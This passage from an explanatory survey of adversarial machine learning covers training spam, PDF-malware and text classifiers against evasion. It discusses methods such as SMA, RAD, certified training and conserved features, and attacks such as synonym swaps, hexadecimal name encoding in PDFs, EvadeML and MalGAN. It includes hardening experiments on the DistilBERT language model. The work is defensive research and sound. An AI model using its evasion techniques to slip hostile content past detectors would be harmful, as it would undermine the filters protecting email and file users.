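The same reasoning applies to a spam filter with merged features. Merging raises the cost of the lowest-cost useful edit from zero to the cost of adding or deleting a word. If adding one innocent word would get half of the blocked spam past the filter, the median evasion cost is still no more than the cost of adding that word. To raise the median further, the defender needs evidence harder for the spammer to give up, such as the link the recipient is supposed to click.

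## How can a classifier be trained against a predicted attacker?

Merging interchangeable words protects a filter from swaps, but the filter still learns its weights from unaltered emails, so training doesn't account for spammers adding or deleting words. A defender can also judge each possible set of weights by how well it works after spammers respond to it. The defender then needs a cost function during training as well as testing, because the spammers' responses depend on it.

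### The adversarial risk

A learning algorithm usually chooses the weights w that minimise the total loss on the training set plus a penalty on large weights. The loss measures how wrong an email's score f(x) is. A common choice is the hinge loss, which is max(0, 1 − f(x)) for spam and max(0, 1 + f(x)) for legitimate email. Every mistake has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the total hinge loss is at least the number of mistakes.

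To allow for attackers, Li and Vorobeychik replace each malicious email x_i with the attacker's response to the filter, written O(w, x_i):

L_A(w) = Σ_{benign i} l(f(x_i), −1) + Σ_{malicious i} l(f(O(w, x_i)), +1) + δ‖w‖.

Here l is the loss, the last term is the penalty, and δ sets the penalty's strength. The total is called the adversarial risk, and the function O the attack oracle. If the loss counts mistakes and there is no penalty, the adversarial risk equals the adversarial error on the training set times the number of emails.

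In the five-word example, suppose the spammer has a budget of 1. Under the distance-based cost function, every evasion exceeds the budget, so the spammer sends the ideal email with "money" and "free". It scores 5 and adds nothing to the risk. Under the equivalence-based function, the spammer sends "cash" and "gratis" instead. This email scores 0 and has a loss of 1, which the learning algorithm can try to reduce by changing the weights.

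Raising the weight of "cash" to 1.5 and the weight of "gratis" to 1 would solve the problem. The lowest-scoring email within budget would then contain "cash", "gratis" and "meeting", and its score would be 0.5, high enough for the filter to block it. But a legitimate email containing only "cash" would score 1.5 instead of 0, raising its loss from 1 to 2.5. Minimising the adversarial risk means weighing such losses against the spam the filter would catch.

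Training against a predicted attacker is harder than ordinary training because a small change in the filter's weights can make a spammer switch to a completely different email. Evaluating each candidate filter also requires solving the attackers' problem again. Researchers call this a bi-level problem, since one optimisation contains another.

### Writing the attackers' choices as constraints

In 2014, Li and Vorobeychik proposed the Stackelberg game multi-adversary model (SMA), which is designed to minimise the adversarial risk directly. It trains a linear classifier with the hinge loss and an l1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the weights. This penalty tends to set weights to exactly 0, so training also selects features. A separate parameter sets how much losses on legitimate email count relative to losses on spam.

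SMA expresses the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, in which all the formulas are linear but some variables must be whole numbers. Standard software can solve such programs if they are small enough. The program contains a list of candidate attacks, each a feature vector, and a table with the cost c_aj of candidate a for attacker j. It also has two kinds of variable that must be 0 or 1:

- r_a is 1 if candidate a passes the filter.
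- z_aj is 1 if attacker j chooses candidate a. Each attacker chooses exactly one.

The following constraint, which applies to every candidate a', keeps attackers from choosing an evasion that costs more than necessary:

Σ_a z_aj c_aj ≤ c_a'j + M(1 − r_a').

M is a very large number. If a' passes the filter, the last term is 0, so the attacker's choice can cost no more than a'. If the filter blocks a', the last term is so large that the constraint has no effect. When the chosen candidate is over budget, the program uses the score of the ideal email instead.

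Computing an attacker's score means multiplying z by a weight w, which isn't a linear operation. The program therefore replaces each product with a new variable m and these inequalities:

−Mz ≤ m ≤ Mz and w − M(1 − z) ≤ m ≤ w + M(1 − z).

If z is 0, the first pair forces m to be 0. If z is 1, the second pair forces m to equal w.

The cost function appears only in the table, so the defender can use either kind without changing the rest of the program. For the spammer in the example, the entry for "cash" and "gratis" is 4 under the distance-based cost and 0 under the equivalence-based cost. The costs don't have to satisfy the triangle inequality or come from a convex function, since the solver only compares numbers.

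The program that Li and Vorobeychik printed in 2018 seems to lack a constraint requiring the attacker's choice to pass the classifier. It requires only that the choice cost no more than the cheapest candidate that passes. Suppose the candidates are deleting "free", which costs 1 and fails, and deleting both "money" and "free", which costs 2 and succeeds. A spammer with a budget of 2 would delete both words, but the solver could assign the spammer the edit that fails because that lowers the defender's loss. Adding the constraint z_aj ≤ r_a fixes this, as long as each attacker also has an option to give up that costs more than the budget. The article's text describes the intended rule correctly, so the experiments may have used a corrected program.

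### Making the program small enough

A complete list of candidates would contain every possible vector. Li and Vorobeychik told their reviewers that the number of constraints would be on the order of m × 2^n for m malicious emails and n features. The Enron training set has 1,586 spam emails, so even 30 features would produce about 1.7 trillion constraints.

The first shortcut groups the spam into 100 clusters and treats the average of each cluster as one attacker's ideal instance. Using 80 to 100 clusters gave nearly the best performance observed and took much less time than using more.

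One reviewer asked whether the clustering used the equivalence-based cost. Li and Vorobeychik replied that they had used the l2 distance, and that the data probably didn't contain many distinct adversaries. The l2 distance fits substitution attacks poorly because it ignores which words are interchangeable. An email with only "money" is as far from one with only "cash" as it is from one with only "meeting". Averaging the emails in a cluster also creates fractional values, but the equivalence-based formula is defined only for 0 and 1. If half the emails contain "money" and the other half "cash", the average has 0.5 of each. Using a typical email from each cluster instead of the average would avoid this second problem.

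The second shortcut, constraint generation, builds the list of candidates gradually. The defender starts with a few random attacks and solves the program to get a filter. A search then finds each attacker's response to this filter. The defender adds these responses to the list and solves the program again. The process ends when the searches find no new responses.

Li and Vorobeychik call SMA exact in 2018, but their 2014 description of the result as a local optimum is safer, because the search for responses is heuristic and a missing candidate can make the program overestimate a good filter's loss. Suppose a spammer's true response to some filter costs 2 and scores 0, for a hinge loss of 1, but the list contains only a costlier evasion that scores −4, for a loss of 5. If the budget allows both, the program overestimates this filter's loss by 4 and may settle on a worse filter. The missing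 candidate would then never be added, because the program only searches for responses to filters it has chosen.

### How SMA compared with earlier methods

Li and Vorobeychik compared SMA with an ordinary support vector machine and with two versions of the Stackelberg prediction game, one with a linear loss and one with a logistic loss. Brückner and Scheffer introduced this game in 2011. In it, too, the learner moves first and plans for the attacker's best response. The cost and query budgets were 5 and 5, then 20 and 10, as in the tests of merging.

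SMA had a much lower error than all three alternatives on Enron, Ling-spam and the advertisements, at both pairs of budgets. This included Ling-spam, where merging features had done relatively poorly. Li and Vorobeychik told the reviewers that the methods ranked fairly consistently at other budgets.

The tests favoured SMA in some respects. Stackelberg prediction games require features that can take any value, so they prepare for attackers who can remove half a word. SMA trained against the same kind of search that the test attackers used, but real spammers may search differently. The small query budgets are as much of a weakness here as in the tests of merging.

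In 2018, Li and Vorobeychik also compared SMA with a support vector machine that penalises the largest weight, the appropriate penalty for an l1 cost. SMA significantly outperformed it too. Part of the difference may arise because a general penalty guards against changes to legitimate emails as much as changes to spam, although only spammers alter their emails.

The main text of the 2014 paper does not specify which cost function the test attackers had. The 2018 article describes the costs in its version of the comparison as based on l1 distance, which suggests the distance-based function. But in their reply to the reviewers, Li and Vorobeychik say that one of the 2014 graphs is similar to a plot that, in the published paper's layout, shows the equivalence-based cost. Because the cost function is unclear, the comparison is weak evidence that SMA protects against synonyms, though it is still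 good evidence that planning for a predicted attacker can help.

When Li and Vorobeychik gave attackers more queries, SMA produced filters with more nonzero weights, so they used more features. This fits their argument that removing features lets attackers substitute ones the filter doesn't monitor. It is also more direct evidence than the shift in their cross-validation curves, because the training method itself kept more features.

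This advice is of limited use with SMA, though. Li and colleagues reported in 2016 that SMA could handle only 10 to 30 features, while the Enron experiments had started from a pool of 3,000.

### Retraining on simulated evasions

To handle more features, Li and colleagues proposed a method called RAD, short for "retraining with adversarial examples". It works with any learning algorithm and has four steps:

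1. Train a classifier on the current data.
2. Use the attack oracle to compute each malicious email's response to the classifier.
3. Add each response that is not already in the data, with the label "malicious".
4. Repeat until no response is new.

Other researchers, including Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph in their work on tree ensembles, had already retrained classifiers on simulated attacks. RAD mainly contributes a fixed procedure that its developers could analyse.

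In the five-word example with a budget of 1 and the equivalence-based cost, the spammer's first response contains "cash" and "gratis". Suppose retraining on it gives each of these words a weight of 1. The spammer can then add "meeting", which brings the score back to 0, so RAD adds this email to the training data too. If the next round raises the weight of "cash" to 1.5, no email within the budget passes the filter. The oracle then returns the ideal email, and training ends because that email is already in the data. Under the distance-based cost, RAD would have stopped after the first round without changing the filter, because the spammer could not evade it within the budget.

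Synonyms can slow RAD. If "funds" is also interchangeable with "money", the spammer may switch to it once the filter has learned about "cash", and RAD then needs another round. Merging handles all known synonyms at once. A defender could also speed up RAD by adding several attacker responses with equally low cost in each round.

When the feature space is finite, as with binary features, RAD must eventually stop because there are only a finite number of responses to add. In the experiments, it took between 5 and 20 rounds.

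### Why the final loss is an upper bound

Li and colleagues prove that RAD's final training loss is at least as high as the lowest adversarial risk that any classifier of the same type could achieve. Let w̄ be the final weights and N_i the set of responses that RAD has stored for malicious email i. The final loss is

L_N(w̄) = Σ_{benign i} l(f(x_i), −1) + Σ_{malicious i} Σ_{x ∈ N_i ∪ {x_i}} l(f(x), +1) + δ‖w̄‖.

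The proof has three steps:

1. RAD stopped because no response was new, so the attacker's response to w̄, O(w̄, x_i), is already among the stored versions of email i.
2. Losses are never negative. Keeping only the loss on this response and dropping the other versions can therefore only lower the sum. What remains is the adversarial risk of the final classifier, so L_N(w̄) ≥ L_A(w̄).
3. The final classifier's risk cannot be below the lowest possible risk, so L_A(w̄) ≥ min_w L_A(w).

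Step 2 matters most in practice because it limits the risk of the classifier that the defender will use. That risk is low if the final loss is low, but it may also be low when the final loss is high. For example, suppose RAD has stored ten evasions of one spam email, and each of the eleven versions has a loss of 0.5. Together they add 5.5 to the final loss, but the spammer can send only one version, which causes a loss of 0.5.

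Storing so many versions also gives spam more weight in training, which could lead the filter to block more legitimate email. The defender can't restore the balance by removing or down-weighting the added emails, because the proof holds only if they are all kept at full weight.

### What the proof assumes about the attacker

The bound depends on the oracle. If real attackers find better evasions than the oracle does, the stored responses will not include them. This is a serious limitation because finding the best evasion is NP-hard in many models. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems* (2025), for example, an Android malware detector stayed more than 83% accurate against 15 kinds of attack, but a new attack with no limit on its changes succeeded 94.56% of the time.

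For attackers without a fixed budget, Li and colleagues use coordinate greedy, the random feature-by-feature search with restarts mentioned earlier. Let p_L be the chance that the search misses the best response after L restarts, and B the number of malicious emails. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − p, the lowest possible adversarial risk, with the loss counting mistakes, is no more than RAD's final loss plus

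B p_L + (√(log² p − 8 B p_L log p) − log p) / 2.

With 1,000 spam emails, a 1% chance of a miss and p = 0.05, the formula adds about 19 mistakes. It still adds 3 if the search never misses.

This guarantee may be too optimistic for the final filter. RAD stops when the searches find nothing new, so it is more likely to stop in a round where they happened to miss an evasion. A defender can reduce this risk by running a new, more thorough search after training and resuming RAD if that search finds new evasions.

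For a linear filter, the defender can use the exact calculation for the equivalence-based cost with free swaps and unit weights instead of a heuristic search.

The proof also assumes that the oracle returns a single response, whereas a spammer with free swaps may have several tied for the lowest cost. With a fixed budget, each of these counts as one mistake, but their hinge losses can differ because some may score further below 0. If the oracle always returns the lowest-scoring of the lowest-cost evasions, the bound covers the others too.

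### Free swaps in the second attack model

In the second attack model, the spammer has no fixed budget and minimises min{0, f(x)} + c(x, x^A), which rewards a lower, more innocent score only once it is below 0. This is difficult to compute, so Li and colleagues minimise f(x) + c(x, x^A) instead. Their analysis assumes that the cost is 0 only if the email is unchanged and that the cost is strictly convex (it curves upwards everywhere). Free swaps violate both assumptions, but most of the analysis doesn't need these assumptions.

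Lemma 4.1 states that the simpler problem finds a successful evasion whenever evasion is worthwhile in the original problem. If a spammer gains by sending some x that passes, then f(x) + c(x, x^A) is below 0, the value of sending a blocked ideal email unchanged. The minimum of the simpler problem is therefore also below 0. Since costs are never negative, the score at this minimum is below 0 and the email passes. This argument requires only that costs are never negative and that changing nothing is free, so it still holds when swaps are also free.

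The main bound on RAD also still holds, since it requires no assumption about the cost function and depends only on the oracle. The version for searches with restarts, which relies on the lemma and depends only on the number of mistakes, holds too.

The corollary stating that the two problems have the same unique solution fails under the equivalence-based cost. If the filter treats "cash" and "funds" alike and both can replace "money" at zero cost, there is no unique solution. The corollary does not cover an l1 distance either, because that distance is not strictly convex. It also applies only to continuous features, so it does not cover a filter with binary bag-of-words features, whichever cost function the defender uses.

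### Retraining at a larger scale

Li and colleagues compared RAD with SMA on the Enron emails using 30 binary features. They measured performance with the F1 score, which is high only if a filter catches most spam and most of what it blocks is spam. RAD did nearly as well as SMA, especially against attackers who were more sensitive to cost, and its running time grew much more slowly as the problem got larger. An ordinary support vector machine was considerably easier to evade than either.

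They then used RAD with 2,000 Enron features and four learning algorithms: logistic regression, naive Bayes, a support vector machine and a neural network. RAD made all four substantially harder to evade. When the features were word frequencies instead of binary values, retrained classifiers performed almost equally well however little attackers cared about cost. On unaltered inputs, RAD was never significantly worse and was sometimes better. But that comparison used images of handwritten digits, so it is only indirect evidence about whether the additional spam makes a filter block more legitimate email.

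Without retraining, the choice of features affected which algorithms were easy to evade. With word frequencies, the neural network was harder to evade than the linear classifiers, but with binary features it was easier to evade than any of the other algorithms. A defender therefore can't assume that a more complex classifier is safer.

The supplement includes tests in which both sides used the equivalence-based cost, and Li and colleagues describe the results for their alternative cost functions as similar. These tests are more direct evidence for training against substitution than the SMA comparison. In them, the defender predicted the attacker's cost function correctly, but in other tests in the supplement the defender assumed the wrong one. The oracle could also be a model of how people rewrite emails, since it doesn't have to minimise a cost.

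### Certified training against substitutions

RAD trains a classifier against the evasions its oracle finds. Certified training instead uses an upper bound on the harm any allowed substitution could do, so its guarantee does not depend on a search for evasions.

For a linear filter, the worst-case score is simple to calculate if no two words in the email share a substitute. The defender replaces each word with its lowest-weight substitute and adds up the weights. In the original five-word filter, "money" and "free" become "cash" and "gratis", and the worst-case score is 0. If the substitutes have weights of 1.5 and 1, the worst-case score is 2.5, so no combination of swaps can get the email past the filter. The learning algorithm then minimises the loss on this worst-case score instead of the original score of 5.

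Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) extended this idea to neural networks in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*. A network represents words as points in space, so they drew a box around each word and its substitutes. They calculated the range of values that each layer could produce from points in these boxes, a technique called interval bound propagation. The final range gives a worst-case score that covers every combination of substitutions. On film reviews, a network trained this way was 75% accurate under attack, compared with 8% for ordinary training and 35% for training on additional reviews with random substitutions.

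The boxes also contain points that don't correspond to any word, so the calculated worst case can be worse than any real substitution. The method may then fail to certify a text that is safe, and training may reduce the classifier's accuracy to prevent attacks nobody could carry out. S-GBT is a more recent method for certifying classifiers against word substitutions.

Certified training of this kind assumes that listed substitutions have zero cost and every other edit is impossible. It therefore needs no cost budget, but its guarantee does not cover a spammer who deletes "money" or adds "meeting". For a linear filter with unit costs for these edits, the defender can extend the calculation by subtracting the largest reduction in score that the spammer's budget allows after the swaps. In the retrained five-word filter, a budget of 1 can lower the score from 2.5 to 0.5, so the filter still blocks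 every version of the email within that budget.

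## What happens if the defender underestimates the attacker?

Each of these training methods prepares the filter for the attacker that the defender has in mind. The argument that underestimating the attacker leads to a weak filter has four steps:

1. The defender overstates the cost of some edits, such as synonym swaps.
2. With the budget fixed, some edits that the spammer can afford look too expensive, so the defender considers too few possible attacks.
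3. The defender tests the filter against these attacks only and reports too low an error.
4. A filter trained against these attacks alone is not robust to the real ones.

The first three steps follow if every assumed cost is at least as high as the true cost, because lowering the attacker's costs cannot reduce the error. The fourth step is an empirical claim, since training against a weak attacker may also protect against a stronger one.

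In a hypothetical example, a defender trains a spam filter using a distance-based cost function and reports an error of 8%. Against real spammers the error is 20%, and a filter trained with the correct cost function would have had an error of 18%. The reported error was 12 percentage points too low, but training with the wrong cost function added only 2 points to the true error.

### Why training against deletions can stop synonyms

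Suppose a spammer's ideal email contains "money", "free" and "loan". The filter gives "money" a weight of 3, "free" a weight of 2 and "meeting" a weight of −2. "Loan" and the synonyms "cash" and "gratis" have a weight of 0. The defender uses unit distance costs and assumes a budget of 2. Under these assumptions, the spammer can delete "money" and "free", which leaves a score of 0, and the email passes.

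Retraining on this evasion might raise the weight of "loan" to 1. Every version within two changes of the ideal email then scores at least 1, so the filter blocks them all. The retrained filter also blocks the email with "cash", "gratis" and "loan", which scores 1. The defender never considered that email because it is four changes away from the ideal one.

Replacing word i with word j changes a linear filter's score by the difference in their weights, w_j − w_i. If w_j is not negative, the swap lowers the score by no more than deleting word i does. So a filter that blocks every version of an email with up to k words deleted also blocks every version with up to k such swaps.

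This protection fails if the spammer also replaces "loan" with "credit" and "credit" has a weight of 0, because the score then falls to 0 and the email passes. Since swaps are free, the spammer can make any number of them, but the defender prepared for only two changes. A substitute with a negative weight, such as a synonym that is common in legitimate email, lowers the score by more than deleting the original word would.

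The defender can also underestimate the attacker's budget. If the defender had assumed a budget of 1, it would have found no evasions of the original filter and left it unchanged, so "cash", "gratis" and "loan" would still pass. A spammer whose true budget is 3 can evade even the retrained filter without any synonyms, because deleting "money" and "free" and adding "meeting" gives a score of −1. Training against a fixed budget does little to make the filter resist attacks that cost slightly more.

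### Training with the wrong cost function

In the supplement to their 2016 paper, Li and colleagues tested RAD on the Enron emails, with binary features, when the defender assumes the wrong cost function. The defender assumed an exponential cost in both tests, while the attackers had a quadratic cost in one and the equivalence-based cost in the other.

The quadratic test reveals little about synonyms because, on binary features, both costs depend only on the number of changed words. Each additional change adds the same amount to the quadratic cost, whereas under the exponential cost with λ = 1, the first change adds about 1.4 and the tenth about 4. The defender therefore misjudges how many words attackers will change, but not which kinds of change they prefer.

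The equivalence-based test is the relevant one because the exponential cost counts a synonym swap as two changes. The supplement presents its results as graphs without stating error rates, and the 2016 evidence on free swaps is a single plotted comparison on one data set. The supplement's text discusses only the quadratic case, where it reports that RAD still defends efficiently. The main paper nevertheless concludes that the method is robust to a misspecified cost function, and Li and Vorobeychik repeated this in 2018, reporting "considerable robustness of RAD to several model misspecifications".

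This conclusion seems to conflict with the 2014 paper's warning that a distance-based model significantly underestimates attackers who can substitute features. Both can be true. The 2014 warning rested mainly on tests of ordinary classifiers, which measured how much error the defender would fail to predict. The later tests measured how well a retrained classifier withstands attacks. A distance-based cost could give a poor estimate of the error and still produce useful training examples, as it does in the "loan" example. If this is generally true, the equivalence-based cost is more valuable for testing filters than for training them.

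Searching for attacks from more starting points makes the defender more likely to find the best attack under the assumed cost function. It can't correct a mistake in that function, so the real attacker may prefer a different attack.

Li and colleagues also tried replacing the optimising attacker with a model of human behaviour. Ke, Li and Vorobeychik had fitted this model to edits from an earlier experiment, in which people tried to get ten spam and phishing emails past a filter. Retraining a filter on the model's predictions made it significantly more robust to the edits people had made. This is encouraging, but the test covered only ten emails, and the model was fitted to edits from the same experiment.

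### Malicious PDF files

In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2017) ran a harder test, in which the attacks had to work on real files. They hardened four detectors of malicious PDF files by iterative retraining, as in RAD. The simulated attacker changed feature vectors directly and was penalized for the squared l2 distance from the original. The researchers then attacked the detectors with EvadeML, which alters actual PDF files.

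EvadeML randomly deletes, inserts and swaps objects inside a malicious file. It runs each variant in a sandbox, an isolated system, to check whether the file still does harm, and builds on the most promising variants for up to 20 generations. For comparison, Tong and colleagues trained detectors on EvadeML's own output to represent a defender who predicts the attack correctly.

Two of the detectors, SL2013 and its successor Hidost, look at a file's structure. Their features record whether certain paths through the file's objects exist. The other two are versions of PDFRate, which uses a file's content and metadata, such as its size and the positions of keywords. One version has real-valued features and the other binary ones. The table gives the share of 100 malicious test files for which EvadeML failed to find an evasion:

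| Detector | Not hardened | Trained on altered vectors | Trained on EvadeML's files |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 62% | 96% |
| Hidost | 2% | 70% | 98% |
| PDFRate, real-valued | 2% | 100% | 96% |
| PDFRate, binary | 100% | 100% | 100% (no retraining needed) |

For the structural detectors, the distance-based model provided much of the available protection but left a large gap. It gained 46 of the 80 points separating the unhardened SL2013 from the one trained on real attacks, and 68 of the 96 points for Hidost. It left no gap for the real-valued PDFRate. The same kind of cost function can therefore be adequate for one set of features and inadequate for another, even when the task and the attack are the same.

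A defender who suspects that the assumed costs are too high might lower them all. Tong and colleagues tried this with SL2013 by reducing the weight of the cost from 0.05 to 0.005, which let the simulated attacker make far more changes. The detector became only slightly more robust, and its performance on unaltered files dropped noticeably. Lowering every cost by the same factor doesn't correct the relative costs of different edits.

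### Features the attacker has to keep

The distance-based attacker in these experiments was weaker than a real attacker in one respect, because its cost function penalized harmless additions that a real attacker can make with almost no effort. But it could also delete the code that made the file dangerous, which a real attacker would not do. Tong and colleagues corrected this second mistake by identifying conserved features, which they define as features that an attacker can't change individually without breaking the malicious function. An example is the path `/OpenAction/JS`, which leads to a script that runs when someone opens the file.

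Tong and colleagues found eight conserved features among SL2013's 6,087, seven among Hidost's 961 and four among the binary PDFRate's 135. They then repeated the retraining with the added rule that the simulated attacker could not change these features. In a distance-based cost function, this rule gives the conserved features infinite weight, which Nelson and colleagues' formula already allowed. For spam, Tong and colleagues suggest that the presence of a link or an attachment could be a conserved feature.

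The rule weakens the simulated attacker by leaving it fewer edits to choose from. Even so, robustness to EvadeML rose from 62% to 87% for SL2013 and from 70% to 100% for Hidost, so training against a weaker attacker does not always produce a weaker detector. Performance on unaltered files also improved compared with ordinary distance-based retraining.

A likely explanation is that the unrestricted attacker filled the training set with bad examples. When it deletes the script from a malicious vector, the result may describe a harmless file, but the vector keeps its "malicious" label during retraining. The detector then learns to flag harmless files and to give less weight to the script, which real attackers can't easily remove. A good model of the attacker therefore has to exclude edits that would ruin the attack as well as include easy ones.

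The results depend heavily on which features the defender fixes. Tong and colleagues also tried fixing only the features related to JavaScript, the obvious choice for an expert. SL2013 then resisted EvadeML for all 100 files, better than with the full list, but Hidost resisted it for only 53, worse than with no fixed features. Ordinary feature selection is also an unreliable guide. When they used a standard method to reduce SL2013 to eight features, only three were conserved, and the resulting classifier was easy to evade.

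A detector that used only the eight conserved features resisted EvadeML every time. But when the researchers set it to flag 4% of harmless files, it missed 11% of ordinary malicious ones. The conserved features worked better as limits on the simulated attacker than as the detector's only inputs.

### Preparing for one real attack

EvadeML is a powerful attack on real files, but defenders who prepare for it can still underestimate attackers who use another attack. Tong and colleagues tested this with MalGAN, which uses neural networks to choose features to add to a malicious file. Most of the detectors that EvadeML could hardly evade, whether they had been retrained on its files or not retrained at all, had a robustness of 0% against MalGAN. All three detectors trained on altered vectors with conserved features fixed had a robustness of 100%.

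Retraining covers only the evasions that an attack finds, and EvadeML's search seems to have missed many. The search through feature vectors was less realistic but explored a wider range of evasions. MalGAN did not introduce a new kind of edit, since EvadeML can insert objects too.

Another attack by Tong and colleagues closely resembles feature cross-substitution. The PDF standard allows a name to be written in hexadecimal codes, so `/#4a#53` means the same as `/JS`. The software that extracted PDFRate's features did not recognise the coded form. The attack rewrote seven such names in hexadecimal, which hid the features from the detector but left the malicious function intact. In the 2014 paper's terms, each name and its coded form belong to the same equivalence class, and swapping them has zero cost.

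A detector that used only PDFRate's four conserved features missed every file. The real-valued PDFRate trained on EvadeML's files had a robustness of about 30%. The real-valued and binary versions trained on altered vectors with an ordinary l2 cost both caught every file, and the binary version with conserved features fixed caught 98%.

This is the clearest evidence that a defender who ignores equivalence classes can still produce a detector that resists substitution. The reason appears to be the same as in the "loan" example. Since the coded names were invisible to the detector, swapping a name had the same effect as deleting it, and the detector had been trained against a simulated attacker that deleted many features. The test is narrow, however, because the attack made a fixed set of seven swaps without adapting to the detector. An attacker who searched for the most damaging combination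 of swaps might do better.

### Typos are poor preparation for synonyms

A defender who uses an equivalence-based cost can also underestimate the attacker if the equivalence classes contain the wrong substitutes. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) provide evidence on this in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, although they do not use the term "equivalence-based cost". They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify film reviews, offensive tweets and news articles. They then hardened it with DeepWordBug, which changes characters inside important words, and attacked it with TextFooler and PWWS, which replace words with synonyms. For comparison, they hardened other copies with TextFooler.

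The table shows the model's accuracy on the altered texts:

| Data set | Attack | Not hardened | Hardened with typos | Hardened with synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | TextFooler | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Film reviews | PWWS | 12.2% | 19.6% | 27.5% |
| Tweets | TextFooler | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| Tweets | PWWS | 18.5% | 28.0% | 45.0% |
| News | TextFooler | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
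| News | PWWS | 32.4% | 39.9% | 45.7% |

Hardening with typos always helped, but only 12% to 56% as much as hardening with synonyms. Dyrmishi and colleagues put the gap at up to 16.94 percentage points, but that is the largest gap for PWWS, and their results for TextFooler on tweets show a gap of 24 points. Generating up to four times as many typos did not help, so the problem was the kind of example rather than the number.

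Li and Vorobeychik's main equivalence classes grouped words that differ by up to two letters, which makes them closer to DeepWordBug's typos than to TextFooler's synonyms. These results suggest that a defender who trained with such classes would remain vulnerable to a spammer who substitutes synonyms. Knowing the attack was not enough either, since even models hardened with synonyms misclassified more than half of the altered texts in every comparison.

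The less realistic attack is faster, which gives defenders a practical reason to use it. DeepWordBug took 0.15 seconds per example, while TextFooler took 0.7. The difference was far larger for Windows malware, where AIMED, a realistic attack, took 45 seconds to alter a program file and a standard attack on feature vectors took 0.002. However, Dyrmishi and colleagues found that hardening the malware detector with unrealistic examples could not protect it against AIMED.

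Hardening with an unrealistic attack worked perfectly in the third case, the detection of traffic from botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. The realistic attack, FENCE, keeps related features consistent. For example, the total number of bytes must equal the number of connections times the bytes per connection. The unrealistic attack, PGD, ignores these rules, and none of its examples satisfied them. Under FENCE, the unhardened detectors had accuracies of 0%, 71% and 85% on three data sets. Hardening with either attack raised all three to 100%.

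Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the different results by how far each attack moves an example and in which direction. This account seems incomplete, because protection was partial for text and complete for botnets, even though the directions of the realistic and unrealistic attacks were about as similar for text (0.89 and 0.92 on a scale where 1 means identical) as for botnets (0.88 to 0.97). Protection was also complete on two botnet data sets where FENCE moved examples about four times as far as PGD did.

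The edits each attack can make offer a simpler explanation. In training, PGD and FENCE had the same l2 distance limit, but FENCE also had to obey the traffic rules. PGD could therefore make every change that FENCE could, so the defender had prepared for an attacker at least as strong as the real one. But DeepWordBug can't replace a word with its synonym, so no amount of training on its output would cover the synonym attacks.

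### What a defender can learn without knowing the costs

Theorists have asked when a defender can succeed without knowing what the attacker can do. In 2023, Lechner, Pathak and Urner, in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets*, studied a defender who has a list of possible attackers, knows that the real one is on it, but doesn't know which one it is. Each attacker has a perturbation set u(x), which contains the versions of x that the attacker can produce. For an attacker with a cost function and a budget, this is

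u(x) = {x' : c(x', x) ≤ B_c}.

In this model, the attacker can alter legitimate inputs as well as malicious ones. One attacker is at least as strong as another if, whichever of the available classifiers the defender picks, it can change the label of every input whose label the other can change. A list of attackers is totally ordered if, in every pair, one is at least as strong as the other. For example, attackers who share a cost function but have different budgets form a totally ordered list, because an attacker with a larger budget can make every change that one with a smaller budget can.

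The first theorem covers totally ordered lists when some available classifier would make no mistakes against the real attacker. The defender can then learn a robust classifier from unaltered examples, provided the available classifiers have a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible they are. Linear filters meet this condition.

The defender can find the strongest attacker on the list that some classifier resists perfectly on the training data, and then use that classifier. Since some classifier resists the real attacker, the chosen attacker is at least as strong as the real one. In this setting, the defender can safely plan for the chosen attacker because doing so adds no errors on the training data.

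Real spam rarely allows a perfect filter. Lechner and colleagues prove that without one, unaltered examples are not enough, even if the list is totally ordered. Suppose a filter must block some additional legitimate email to resist spammers with a budget of 5, but not to resist those with a budget of 1. The best filter then depends on the true budget, but unaltered emails look the same in both cases. The defender has to guess, and will miss spam if the guess is too low or block legitimate email for no benefit if it is too high.

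The missing information has to come from the attacker. Lechner and colleagues show that the defender can succeed with a perfect attack oracle, which takes a classifier and an input and either returns an evasion that the real attacker could use or certifies that none exists. The oracles in RAD do not meet this requirement, because they compute attacks from the defender's own assumptions about costs. Observing real spammers would provide evasions, but it would not certify that no evasion exists for a given input.

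If the defender is unsure of both the cost function and the budget, the possible attackers form two ordered lists, one for each cost function. The two can't be merged into a single ordered list, because some attackers can each make changes the other can't. For example, a distance-based attacker with a budget of 2 can delete two words but can't replace both with synonyms, while an equivalence-based attacker with a budget of 0 can replace both but can't delete them. Lechner and colleagues extend the oracle result to any finite number of ordered lists, so it covers this case.

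An earlier paper, *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (2021), gives guarantees that don't require a list of possible attackers. These guarantees also rely on interaction with an attacker or an attack oracle, but they depend on the Littlestone dimension, which measures how many mistakes a learner can be forced to make when examples arrive one at a time. This dimension is infinite for many common kinds of classifier with a finite VC dimension. A defender with a suitable list of possible attackers can therefore use a wider range of classifiers, even without knowing which attacker is the real one.

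Lechner and colleagues also consider classifiers that can decline to answer, which they count as a mistake on an unaltered input but not on an altered one. If some available classifier would make no mistakes against the real attacker, the defender can then handle several ordered lists without an oracle. The defender trains a classifier for each list and gives a label only where the classifiers agree. For example, a spam defender could train one filter against distance-based attackers and another against equivalence-based ones, and hold back any email on which the two disagree.

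## Can equivalence classes overestimate the attacker?

A defender who makes the equivalence classes too wide overestimates the attacker. The cost function then treats changes that harm the spammer's message as free, so the defender counts evasions that no spammer would send and reports too high an error. For example, the two-letter rule for misspellings makes it free to replace "cash" with "cost". This may get an offer of "fast cash" past a filter, since "cost" is common in legitimate email, but few people would reply to an offer of "fast cost".

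If the defender's search is exact and the only mistake is setting some costs too low, the true error can't be higher than the reported one. But overestimating the error can still lead the defender to choose the wrong filter. Suppose a defender tests two filters on 100 legitimate and 100 spam emails. Against the lenient filter, 20 spam emails have an evasion that keeps the offer intact, and another 30 have only evasions that ruin it. The strict filter blocks every version of the spam, but it also blocks more legitimate email.

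| Filter | Legitimate emails blocked | Real evasions | Evasions the defender counts | True error | Reported error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
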